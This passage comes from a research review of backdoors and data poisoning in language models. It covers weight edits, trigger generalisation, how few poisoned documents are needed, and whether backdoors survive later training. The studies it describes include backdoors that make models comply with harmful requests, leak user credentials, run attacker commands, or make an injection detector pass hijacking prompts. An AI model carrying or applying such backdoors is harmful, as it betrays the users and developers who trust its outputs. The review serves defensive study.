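An attacker with access to the weights can also change them directly. Li and colleagues review one such method, BadEdit, which builds on the idea that certain layers store knowledge as associations between a cue and a response. Researchers had already used this idea to correct single facts in a model. BadEdit instead writes an association between a trigger and a target output into selected layers. A corrected fact concerns one subject, but a trigger has to work in many contexts, so BadEdit computes the edit from several of them. It also uses ordinary inputs to limit the edit's effect on the model's other behaviour, much as ordinary examples do in training.

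BadEdit worked well on models up to Llama 2 13B in its original tests, which mostly covered classification, changes to facts and the sentiment of dialogue. Weight-editing attacks had much less effect when Li and colleagues ran them on more recent open models. Editing weights directly may suit a fixed association better than a complicated behaviour, but the published tests are too narrow to settle this.

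### A rule or a memorised string?

Backdoors can transfer to inputs outside the poisoned data, as Wan and colleagues showed with unseen tasks and Tan and colleagues with unseen requests, so these models did not simply memorise their poisoned examples. They might still have memorised the trigger as an exact string, which researchers can check by testing similar strings.

The most detailed test of this kind is in Lelle (2026), *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. Lelle trained adapters that turned a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, into a classifier for detecting prompts written to hijack an AI system. The backdoor made it label such prompts as harmless if they began with a citation of a particular internet standard. Lelle then tried 42 opening phrases, some close to the trigger and some unrelated. The table shows the share of malicious prompts that the classifier labelled harmless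 with each type of phrase, for four adapters trained on different numbers of poisoned examples.

| Opening phrase | 15 examples | 20 examples | 25 examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 25% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Similar citations from the same series of standards | 16% | 26% | 92% | 96% |
| Similar citations of other organisations' standards | 8% | 4% | 20% | 17% |
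| Random rare phrases | 3% | 1% | 3% | 3% |

With 50 examples the model had clearly learned more than one string, since nearly any citation from the same series worked. Lelle concludes that it had learned to respond to the series name followed by a number. It had not learned the general idea of citing a technical standard. Lelle also suggests that the model starts by nearly memorising the trigger and generalises later. The evidence for this is thinner, because each column describes a single adapter and similar citations were relatively less effective at 20 examples than at 15.

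The rule also varied with the model and the trigger. When Lelle repeated the experiment with Llama 3.2 1B, the model responded to the first word of the citation, an ordinary English word. At its strongest, the backdoor worked about 90% of the time with any phrase that began with that word, and 5% of the time with other phrases. With a different trigger made of common words, the Qwen model learned a combination of several words. Some substitutions still set off the backdoor, but none of the other types of phrase did. All of these rules fit the poisoned examples equally well. This is one researcher's work on a classifier, but it shows that near-trigger accuracy depends heavily on which near-triggers the tester chooses.

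Souly and colleagues trained models to stop refusing harmful requests after a trigger. One of them, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, complied with 96% of harmful requests that had the trigger. It refused all those without a trigger and 93% of those with a phrase similar to the trigger, so its rule was fairly precise, though not exact. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports much less precise backdoors, which produced harmful answers with alternative trigger words as well as the original ones, and almost regardless of the trigger's position in the prompt. This is evidence against exact memorisation of the trigger, but a general weakening of refusals could explain part of the result. Checking for that requires a comparison with harmful requests that contain no unusual words.

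### What the rule looks like inside a model

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, examined how the harmless language switch works inside Gaperon, a family of English-French models. Its developers had deliberately added triggers during pretraining that make the models switch to French or German. For comparison, the researchers made ten fake triggers for each language with the same number of tokens as the real one. They ran a model on an English text with a fake trigger, replaced some of its internal values with those from runs with the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the first token of the French or German continuation became. A large increase meant that the replaced values carried information about the trigger.

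The model detected the trigger between 7.5% and 25% of the way through its layers. Lasnier and colleagues then examined attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. They listed the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger and the ten that mattered most for French or German text without it. The lists shared three to six heads, where chance would give almost no overlap. Training had apparently connected the trigger to parts of the model that already controlled the output language, instead of creating a separate mechanism.

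*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces the path of the French trigger in more detail. Early attention heads combine the trigger's words, in order, into a signal at the position of the last word. The middle layers carry this signal in a form unlike the model's usual representation of French, and the final layer converts it into a preference for French words.

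Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, broke down the internal values of the same models into simpler features. Some features detected the trigger almost perfectly but had little influence on the output, while others controlled the behaviour. Activating one of these controlling features in the 8-billion-parameter model made the model continue up to 95% of English prompts in French with no trigger present. Inducing German was much harder, probably because the models had seen little German in pretraining.

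These results are consistent with a conditional rule that has separable parts, one that detects the trigger and another that activates an existing ability. They come from one model family and a simple behaviour, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing components in the same way.

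## How many poisoned examples does it take?

A few hundred poisoned documents can install a simple backdoor during pretraining. In the largest published experiment, that number hardly changed as the models and their training data grew. But more complicated backdoors have needed more examples, and the number sometimes depends on the clean data as well.

### The older assumption

Researchers used to describe the size of an attack as a percentage of the training data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, poisoned 0.1% of their models' pretraining data. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that most work on backdoors and defences used low percentages, such as 5% or less, to represent an attacker who can influence only a small part of someone else's data.

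Poisoning about 0.1% of the training data can install a backdoor. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated two of Zhang and colleagues' backdoors, one that makes a model reveal its prompt and one that makes it write gibberish. They put 235 million poisoned tokens into a training run of 210 billion tokens, or about 0.11%. The prompt-revealing backdoor worked even in a model with 179 million parameters. These results don't rule out that a smaller share would also work.

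The difference matters because developers train larger models on more text. The Chinchilla-optimal rule, named after a DeepMind model, recommends about 20 tokens of text per parameter. If a backdoor needed a fixed percentage of the training text to be poisoned, an attacker would have to produce more poison for a larger model, and the largest models would be the hardest to attack. Zhang and colleagues could not test this because they trained models of every size on the same amount of text.

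### Seventy-two pretrained models

Souly and colleagues kept the number of poisoned documents fixed as the training data grew, so the poisoned percentage fell. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data, they tested 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the training data. They ran each setup three times, changing only the random starting conditions, for a total of 72 models.

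The poisoned documents began as ordinary text and turned into gibberish after the trigger. The researchers tested the models by having them continue 300 text excerpts that were not in the training data, with and without the trigger. No model learned the backdoor from 100 poisoned documents, but models of every size learned it from 250. In those models, the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 200, well above the threshold of 50.

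The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. For the largest model, which trained on 260 billion tokens, the share is

$$\frac{250\times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000}=\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.0000016=0.00016\%.$$

The same calculation for the other models shows how much the two ways of counting differ. The last column gives the number of documents of this length that would make up 0.1% of the training data.

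| Model size | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents in 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 154,800 |

For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, like Llama 3 405B, 0.1% of the training data would be nearly nine million documents. An attacker could plausibly write 250 documents, but not nine million. The attacker would also have to get them into the training data, and most text posted on the web never reaches a cleaned dataset.

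The larger models trained on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples. These effects could cancel out, so the comparison between sizes does not by itself show that clean data is irrelevant. The runs with half and double the usual text are a better test because they change the amount of clean data while keeping the model size the same. Graphs published by Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, show that the backdoor appeared in the 600-million-parameter model after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether the model trained on half, the usual amount or double. However, clean data varied only fourfold in these runs, compared with more than twentyfold across the model sizes.

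The same graphs show that the number was only roughly constant. The larger models needed slightly fewer poisoned documents, with the backdoor beginning to appear after about 100 to 125 in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. With 250 documents, the smallest model learned the backdoor last and most weakly, reaching a perplexity increase of about 240 while the larger ones reached 400 or more. With 500, the results for the four sizes were hard to tell apart. Souly and colleagues tested nothing between 100 and 250, so 250 is the smallest number that worked in their tests, but a smaller number might also work.

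Extra clean text may have so little effect because it never contains the trigger, so reducing the training loss on it does little to change what the model does after the trigger. It may still have some effect, since continued clean pretraining slowly weakened the language switch in another of the study's experiments.

### Changing the mixture and the order

Each of the 72 models received its poisoned examples at random points in training. Souly and colleagues tested whether the arrangement mattered by using the language-switch backdoor in Pythia. Pythia's developers had published checkpoints from throughout its pretraining, so the researchers could resume from one of these instead of training a new model each time.

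The poisoned training started halfway through pretraining and continued for 300 batches of 1,024 text sequences. The overall share of poisoned sequences ranged from 0.1% to 5%, depending on how many batches contained poison and how much each of them contained. Models trained on the same number of poisoned sequences switched language at similar rates, whatever the share.

The one exception was that the model needed more poisoned sequences in total when poison made up a larger part of each poisoned batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate weight adjustments on poisoned data, so packing many examples into one batch wastes some of them. Their test with batches of only poisoned documents fits this explanation. The backdoor became strong after only about four weight adjustments, one per batch, but those batches contained more than 4,000 poisoned sequences.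 They do not expect this to matter much in a real attack on pretraining data, because a few hundred documents scattered through billions of tokens would rarely fall into the same batch.

The all-poison test also showed whether timing mattered, because its three checkpoints came after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of the model's 143,000 training batches. The last checkpoint had been trained on four times as much clean text as the first, but needed about the same amount of poison. This comparison used the same learning rate at every checkpoint. With the rates from Pythia's original training, the amount of poison needed was again similar, though the results for the earliest checkpoint were less consistent.

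### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 clean examples

Souly and colleagues then tested whether the same pattern held in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already been post-trained, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. They mixed the poisoned examples at random with 1,000 to 100,000 harmless instructions. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data a hundredfold changed the attack success rate little.

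They summarised the results by having a program search for a simple formula that fitted them. If $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n$ the size of the dataset, the formula for Llama is

$$\text{attack success rate}=0.86\times n^{-0.86^{\beta}}.$$

As $\beta$ grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the size of the dataset stops mattering. To keep the success rate constant as the dataset grows, $0.86^{\beta}\ln n$ has to stay the same. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies $\ln n$ by 5/3, so $\beta$ has to rise by

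$$\frac{\ln(5/3)}{\ln(1/0.86)}\approx 3.4.$$

By this formula, a dataset a hundred times larger needs only three or four more poisoned examples. The formula describes these experiments and is not a general law. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data or to the mathematical operations allowed in the formula can produce a different formula.

The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo were similar. The researchers installed the language switch using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, although they ran many of the tests on the largest dataset only once. The amount of clean data also had little effect on the backdoor for harmful requests, but GPT-3.5 needed more poisoned examples for it than Llama did, and it is unclear why. Tan and colleagues found a threshold for one-word replies similar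 to the one for the language switch.

The learning rate had a much larger effect than the amount of clean data. In GPT-3.5, lowering the learning rate raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The order of the data also mattered, unlike in the pretraining tests. The backdoor was most reliable when the poisoned examples were spread throughout fine-tuning. Placing them at the end worked with 100 or more examples if the learning rate stayed constant, but did much worse if the rate fell during training, because the last adjustments were then very small. The paper is inconsistent about poison placed at the start, describing 20 examples as sufficient in one passage and early poison as mostly ineffective in another.

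In the Llama experiments, the researchers added one harmful request without the trigger for every poisoned example, and trained the model to refuse it. Only the number of harmless instructions varied independently of the number of poisoned examples. The tests therefore show that unrelated clean data hardly reduces the poison's effect, but they do not show what happens when the proportion of closely matching clean examples changes.

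Fine-tuning reduced the Llama model's ordinary ability, though the poison does not seem to have been the cause. On 100 easy science questions, the original model scored 95%, a model fine-tuned with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000 scored 75%, and one fine-tuned without any poison scored 50%. Some answers lost marks because they did not give the letter of the chosen option.

### How far the result reaches

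The pretraining experiments covered only two behaviours, gibberish and a change of language. Both are easy to learn and easy to measure in a base model. Anthropic notes that earlier research had found other backdoors, such as those that insert flaws into code or bypass safety training, harder to install, and that the pattern might not hold for them.

The models were also small by the standards of 2026. Olmo 3 was trained on up to about 20 times as much pretraining text as the largest model in the study. The trend across the study's four model sizes gives some reason to expect that a few hundred documents would still work at that scale, but nobody appears to have published a test. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

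No one appears to have repeated the 250-document experiment with the same behaviour, but *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tested the same number of documents with a harder behaviour, running a command chosen by the attacker. The researchers poisoned the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then trained the models on clean data to become agents that run commands on a computer. With 250 poisoned documents, none of the finished agents ran the attacker's command, even with 32 attempts at each prompt.

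Increasing the number of poisoned examples to 50,000 gave uneven results. The table shows the share of triggered prompts on which the finished agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, when the trigger was a rare string.

| Model size | Pretraining tokens | 50,000 documents as a share | Prompts with the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
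| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the data explains this pattern. Each row describes a single training run, and results vary widely by chance. In Hu and colleagues' main experiment, with poison at 0.1% of the data, three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model ended at anything from 3.8% to 20%. The results also don't show whether 250 documents failed to install the backdoor or whether post-training removed it. Testing the models before post-training would not settle this, because the base models rarely produced the command even when the backdoor later appeared. The zeros therefore do not contradict Souly and colleagues, but they show that 250 documents are not always enough to affect a finished agent.

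Better evidence on harder behaviours comes from fine-tuning. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to leak the user's credentials when the trigger was present. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 training runs, and counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when poison made up almost half the data. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. The percentage of poison showed no steady relationship with success.

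This supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage, though the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. The threshold was also about ten times higher than for the language switch in GPT-3.5. Differences in the model, the training method and the definition of success may explain part of the gap. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance. Four runs with identical data had success rates from 23% to 99.7%, though their training losses were almost the same.

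The percentage of poisoned examples still affected how often the behaviour appeared without the trigger. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models with an installed backdoor showed the behaviour on no more than 2% of inputs without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. Pallakonda and colleagues' clean examples matched the poisoned ones except that they lacked the trigger and the leak, so they taught the model not to leak when the trigger was absent.

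By contrast, *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoors in coding agents carried over to new software projects only when there was at least one poisoned example for every four clean ones. The clean set stayed at about 2,400 examples, so either the number of poisoned examples or their share could explain the result.

### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which clean data made a backdoor stronger, rather than diluting the poison or leaving it alone. They instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German words, in reply to prompts that included a certain name. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on those lists. The copy never answered in German, with or without the name in the prompt.

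They next added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The copy trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained the name, and never otherwise. Training for just as long on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone still produced no German, so the longer training does not explain the result. With twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, the rate was at most 4%.

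Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists provide a contrast. In the poisoned lists, the name always appears with the task of continuing a series of numbers, so the model cannot tell which of the two goes with German. The clean lists contain the task without the name, which shows that the task alone does not call for German. Ordinary examples play a similar part in any backdoor, but here the model did not learn the behaviour at all without the clean lists. Unrelated clean data did not have this effect, and adding it to the mixture weakened the backdoor.

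The share of poisoned examples mattered in these experiments, but not in the way the older assumption would predict. With the dataset fixed at 30,000 lists, German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and fell to zero when all of them were. The backdoor also needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. In a second experiment, the model Gemma 3 4B learned from outdated bird names to answer as if it lived in the 19th century. It did so in 77.3% of triggered answers after training on 600 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones, but in only 7.7% with 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of the same size.

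These poisoned examples were unusual because, unlike those of Souly and colleagues, they did not openly show the behaviour that the model learned. The finding may therefore not apply to most backdoors. It does mean that a developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training a model only on that batch could wrongly conclude that the data is harmless.

### Damage without a trigger

The percentage of poisoned data remains a useful measure for harm that affects ordinary inputs. In the smallest base model that Graf and colleagues trained on poisoned comments, the preference for the favoured company or brand rose by 3 percentage points when poison made up 0.001% of the training tokens, by 9.5 points at 0.01% and by 18.6 points at 0.1%. There was no sharp threshold like the one between 100 and 250 documents. But a larger share also meant more poisoned texts, so these figures cannot separate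 the effect of the share from the effect of the number of texts.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much a model's general quality suffers when part of its pretraining text is corrupted. They compared the perplexity of poisoned and clean models on ordinary text. If $\varepsilon$ is the share of poison and $\Delta$ the relative increase in perplexity, their results roughly followed

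$$\Delta\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

where $C$ and $a$ are constants fitted to the data. If $a$ were 2, as Halder and colleagues show it should be under standard smoothness assumptions, then doubling the share of poison would quadruple the damage. In their experiments $a$ was not a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and the length of training. They used larger shares of poison than most research on backdoors and did not test any triggers.

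Under any formula of this kind, the damage shrinks with the share of poisoned data. If that also holds for very small shares, a few hundred poisoned documents would harm ordinary performance less as the training data grew, but would still install a simple backdoor about as effectively. A developer who checked for poisoning by measuring the model's general quality would then be less likely to notice it in a larger model.

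## Can later training restore lost ability?

Later training can restore some lost ability, but many backdoored models have lost very little. When researchers poison a small share of the pretraining data, the model usually scores about as well on ordinary tests as an unpoisoned one. Fine-tuning a finished agent to install a backdoor has reduced ability more, and a short stage of reinforcement learning has recovered part of the loss.

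### Little loss from poisoned pretraining

Hu and colleagues made the most thorough comparison, because they also trained unpoisoned models of each size through the same stages. Their twelve 4-billion-parameter base models pretrained on data that was 0.1% poison averaged 58.5% on five benchmarks of science questions and common sense. The one unpoisoned model of that size averaged 58.3%, and with only a single run to compare against, a gap of 0.2 points is meaningless. At the two smaller sizes, the poisoned and unpoisoned averages were also within one percentage point of each other. One of the five benchmarks could hardly have revealed a loss, because models this small do little better than guess on it.

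The poisoned and unpoisoned models also performed similarly after clean post-training. Hu and colleagues gave the agents 300 ordinary requests for a computer command. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter agents began the command correctly 67.2% of the time and got all of it right 11.5% of the time, compared with 64.6% and 11.9% for the unpoisoned agent. With 300 requests, the first score has a standard error of nearly three points, so neither difference is evidence that the poison helped or harmed performance.

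Two other pretraining studies found much the same. Bordt and Pawelczyk's model with backdoors answered 55.15% of 10,000 benchmark questions correctly, and a comparable model without them answered 55.51%. The same training run included nine other experiments, and the ten together altered 1.8% of the data, so the backdoors may not have caused even this small gap. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models to give secret responses to secret prompts so that dataset owners could trace the use of their data. They poisoned less than 0.005% of the tokens and found no loss on language benchmarks.

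These results fit the finding by Halder and colleagues that a smaller share of poisoned data does less general damage. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* that ordinary ability also largely survived in a model that fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. However, their attacker controls the training procedure as well as the data.

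### A larger loss from fine-tuning an agent

Syros and colleagues installed backdoors in two models that had already gone through extensive post-training, Qwen3.5 4B and Qwen3.5 9B. They used supervised fine-tuning to install the backdoors, then briefly trained the models with reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks to recover the ability they had lost. They measured ordinary ability on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python software projects, and on TerminalBench-Lite, a smaller set of command-line tasks. The figures in brackets leave out runs that reached the time limit.

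| Model and stage | SWE-bench Verified | TerminalBench-Lite | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 42.9% (51.8%) | 31.0% (42.8%) | – |
| 4B, after fine-tuning | 38.1% (49.7%) | 24.1% (37.9%) | 94.8% |
| 4B, after reinforcement learning | 40.9% (51.1%) | 35.6% (58.4%) | 96.2% |
| 9B, original | 54.3% (59.2%) | 40.9% (51.3%) | – |
| 9B, after fine-tuning | 47.4% (56.9%) | 35.8% (50.5%) | 84.1% |
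| 9B, after reinforcement learning | 47.3% (57.9%) | 36.5% (57.8%) | 83.8% |

The 4B model recovered more of its lost ability than the 9B model. It regained 2.8 of the 4.8 points it had lost on SWE-bench Verified and ended above its original score on TerminalBench-Lite. The 9B model did not recover on SWE-bench Verified. Its score rose to 48.6% partway through reinforcement learning but then fell, ending seven points below the original. On TerminalBench-Lite, it regained only 0.7 of the 5.1 points it had lost.

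Syros and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning recovered "most or all" of the loss. For the 9B model, this conclusion depends on excluding runs that timed out. Without those runs, its SWE-bench score fell from 59.2% to 56.9% after fine-tuning, then rose to 57.9% after reinforcement learning. Much of the raw loss therefore came from the models running more slowly. After fine-tuning, SWE-bench timeouts rose from 46 to 92 for the 9B model and from 103 to 137 for the 4B model. Syros and colleagues suspect that the models learned to reason at greater length from the larger model that wrote their training examples.

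Timeouts can reasonably be counted as failures or left out of the score. They depend partly on the test equipment, which is a reason to leave them out. In *Tmax*, a study of training command-line agents, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that a commercial hosting service often installed software faster than their own machines, which led to fewer timeouts. But an agent that doesn't finish hasn't done the user's work. Leaving out timeouts also means scoring each model on a different set of tasks. If a slow model times out mostly on hard tasks, its score goes up because the remaining tasks are easier.

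This probably inflated the recovery on TerminalBench-Lite. After reinforcement learning, the 9B model scored 36.5% on all runs and 57.8% on those that finished in time. If timed-out runs earned nothing, the share that finished was

$$\frac{36.5}{57.8}\approx 63\%,$$

and if some of them earned partial credit, the share was lower still. At least 37% of runs therefore timed out. Before the backdoor, 23 runs had timed out on this set of about 100 tasks. The model had become slower than it was originally, and its score without timeouts hides this.

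Chance also affects these scores. If a model tries each of 500 tasks once and solves about half, its score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The 4B model's remaining two-point loss on SWE-bench Verified could easily be noise. The 9B model's seven-point loss is harder to explain by chance, although it comes from only one backdoored model.

### Separating the cost of poison from the cost of fine-tuning

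Syros and colleagues compared each backdoored model only with the original. This doesn't show how much of the loss came from the poison, because fine-tuning on clean examples can also make a model worse. Separating the two takes a third model, fine-tuned in the same way without poison. If $S$ is a model's score, then

$$S_{\text{original}}-S_{\text{poisoned}}=\left(S_{\text{original}}-S_{\text{clean}}\right)+\left(S_{\text{clean}}-S_{\text{poisoned}}\right).$$

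The first bracket is the ability lost to fine-tuning, and the second is the ability lost to the poison. Syros and colleagues measured only the left-hand side.

Souly and colleagues included a clean control when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. On their test of easy science questions, the cleanly fine-tuned model lost 45 points and one of the poisoned models lost only 20. This 25-point difference probably arose because the two training sets affected the format of the answers differently, and some answers lost marks for their format. The poison is unlikely to have made the model better at science. Without the control, the poisoned model's whole 20-point loss would have looked like damage from the poison.

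For coding agents, the closest control comes from Ivison and colleagues, who fine-tuned the same 9B model on clean examples of command-line work. Its score on Terminal-Bench Lite fell 6.4 points, from 41.9% to 35.5%, and a larger set of clean examples lowered it to 31.3%. The backdoored model that Syros and colleagues tested lost 5.1 points on this benchmark, so fine-tuning alone could account for its entire loss. The comparison is loose because the two groups used different examples and different software to run the agents. The 6.4-point drop could also be partly chance, since the standard errors in the clean experiment were 2.7 and 4.5 points.

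The same clean examples improved an older and weaker model, Qwen3 8B, from 7.3% to 11.5%. Ivison and colleagues think Qwen3.5 was already too good to benefit from imitating them. The larger collection included examples from weaker models, but the smaller one came from a stronger model in the same series and still did not help Qwen3.5.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers a possible reason why even correct examples can do harm. It analyses a very simple mathematical model that gives one-token answers. Several answers can be correct, but the training examples favour some of them for their style. Learning that preference can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers and disrupt what the model learned earlier. A real agent is far more complicated, but the longer reasoning that Syros and colleagues blame for the timeouts is also a matter of style.

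Tests of reinforcement learning also need a control, because it can improve models that have no damage to repair. Ivison and colleagues applied it to clean models, in a much longer stage than Syros and colleagues used. The 4B model rose from 33.6% to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench Lite, and the 9B model rose from 46.2% to 55.3% on SWE-bench Verified. The backdoored 4B model beat its original score on one benchmark, but it may still have been worse than an unpoisoned model given the same training. A full test would fine-tune the same model with and without poison, give both versions the same reinforcement learning, and repeat the experiment several times. Nobody appears to have published such a test for coding agents.

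### Why reinforcement learning restores some abilities

The same pattern of loss and recovery occurs without any backdoor. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) trained models on a card game in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four cards. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 during training. The researchers then tested the models with these cards counting as 11, 12 and 13. Success under the new rule peaked early in supervised fine-tuning and then declined, even as success under the old rule kept improving. Reinforcement learning recovered some of the lost ability but generally did not beat the earlier peak.

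In the experiment that Jin and colleagues examined most closely, reinforcement learning helped only when the model already succeeded on roughly 40% to 80% of problems under the old rule. Reinforcement learning compares better attempts with worse ones, so it has little effect when nearly all attempts fail or nearly all succeed. A badly damaged model may therefore not be repairable this way.

Jin and colleagues found a similar pattern in a more realistic test. They fine-tuned two models on reasoning examples, then trained them with reinforcement learning on mathematics. The table shows the average score on six benchmarks outside mathematics and, for the larger model, the scores on two of them.

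| Model and test | Best score during fine-tuning | End of fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, average | 55.3% | 51.1% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, following instructions | 61.4% | 52.1% | 52.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, exam questions | 67.1% | 65.7% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, average | 46.4% | 42.0% | 43.6% |

The larger model recovered about 85% of the drop in its average score, and the smaller one about 36%. Even the larger model's average is misleading, because better answers to exam questions made up for its ability to follow precise instructions, which barely returned. A model's score on a coding benchmark could likewise recover while some ability the benchmark does not test remains damaged.

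Part of the explanation may be that reinforcement learning changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that a model forgets more when its output probabilities on the new task move further from the original model's. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate text that someone else wrote, which may be very unlike its own. Reinforcement learning strengthens some of the model's own attempts and tends towards the solutions closest to what the model already does. This explains why reinforcement learning does little new damage, but only partly explains why it repairs old damage. Jin and colleagues suggest that it helps to reward any correct answer, whereas supervised fine-tuning penalises every answer except the one in the training data.

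Reinforcement learning can itself cause a model to lose abilities. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracks individual math and coding problems through training and finds that a model can lose the ability to solve some while it improves on others. Replay, which brings earlier material back into training, reduced the losses that the model did not later recover and better preserved the range of problems it could solve at least once in many attempts. A recovery stage can therefore raise the average score but leave the model worse at particular tasks.

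### How annealing differs from a recovery stage

Annealing may also raise a model's scores late in training, but developers plan it as part of pretraining, whether or not anything has gone wrong. A recovery stage is a response to damage and can use any training method. In Syros and colleagues' scenario, the attacker runs this stage so that people will want to use the model. A defender might also need one, since attempts to remove a backdoor can reduce the model's ability. A developer with poisoned pretraining data, by contrast, would anneal the model without knowing it had a backdoor.

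Annealing's effect on that backdoor is hard to predict. If the higher-quality data contains no poison, annealing is a long period of clean training, which might weaken the backdoor, but the low learning rate might leave it in place. If poison does get into that data, it could be more effective because it comes late in training. Bordt and Pawelczyk added faint numerical marks to some of their training data and found that marks in data used late in training were easier to detect in the finished model.

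Hu and colleagues say it is unknown whether poison persists differently through a final phase of pretraining that lowers the learning rate and changes the kind of text, and no published study appears to have tested this directly. They lowered the learning rate during pretraining in their own experiments, but kept the kind of text the same and scattered the poison throughout. Bordt and Pawelczyk lowered the learning rate to zero over the last tenth of training, and a backdoor still worked at the end. But their poison was also spread through the whole run, so the model was still training on it during the final phase.

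Souly and colleagues came closer to a direct test by removing the poison and continuing to pretrain on clean text, which slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Their main test resumed from the middle of pretraining. An appendix covers clean training at the low learning rates used near the end, but on the ordinary mixture of text. A direct test would install a backdoor during the main part of pretraining, then measure it before and after annealing on clean, higher-quality data. This gap in the evidence matters less for ordinary ability, because poisoned pretraining seems to do little damage to it.

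### What a good benchmark score tells a user

A good score shows that a model can do the tested kind of work when the trigger is absent. It says almost nothing about whether the model has a backdoor. By Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, the odds of a backdoor after seeing a score are

$$\frac{P(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{score})}{P(\text{no backdoor}\mid\text{score})}=\frac{P(\text{backdoor})}{P(\text{no backdoor})}\times\frac{P(\text{score}\mid\text{backdoor})}{P(\text{score}\mid\text{no backdoor})}.$$

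If backdoored models reach a given score as often as clean ones, the last fraction is 1 and the score does not change the odds of a backdoor. Someone who thought that one model in a thousand had a backdoor should still think so after seeing the score. Hu and colleagues' results are close to this case.

A poor score is not much more informative, because clean fine-tuning can lower scores by as much as the backdoored models lost. A user with a trusted copy of the original could compare the two and see that changes had made the model worse, but not whether they included poison. The user would also have to test both copies in the same way. Ivison and colleagues ran the unmodified 9B model on Terminal-Bench Lite with four versions of the software that connects a model to its tools, and its score ranged from 29.0% to 49.4%. A user therefore couldn't detect a five-point loss by comparing a downloaded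 model's score with a published figure.

A developer also can't conclude that a backdoor is fading because scores recover during later training. As the 4B model regained its coding ability, its attack success rate rose slightly, from 94.8% to 96.2%. Syros and colleagues warn that people have a reason to choose a backdoored model if it beats the original on a popular benchmark.

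## Do backdoors from pretraining survive later training?

Some backdoors survive later training. Further pretraining on clean text has weakened a backdoor only slowly, and several backdoors have lasted through post-training. However, the published tests of post-training cover only models of up to 7 billion parameters, and one important backdoor behaviour, complying with harmful requests, did not show up after post-training.

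### Further pretraining on clean text

Souly and colleagues tested what happens to a backdoor when pretraining continues after the poison stops. They used the language-switching backdoor in Pythia, with the poison spread across batches in three ways. Once a model switched language almost every time the trigger appeared, they trained it on at least 1,700 batches of clean text.

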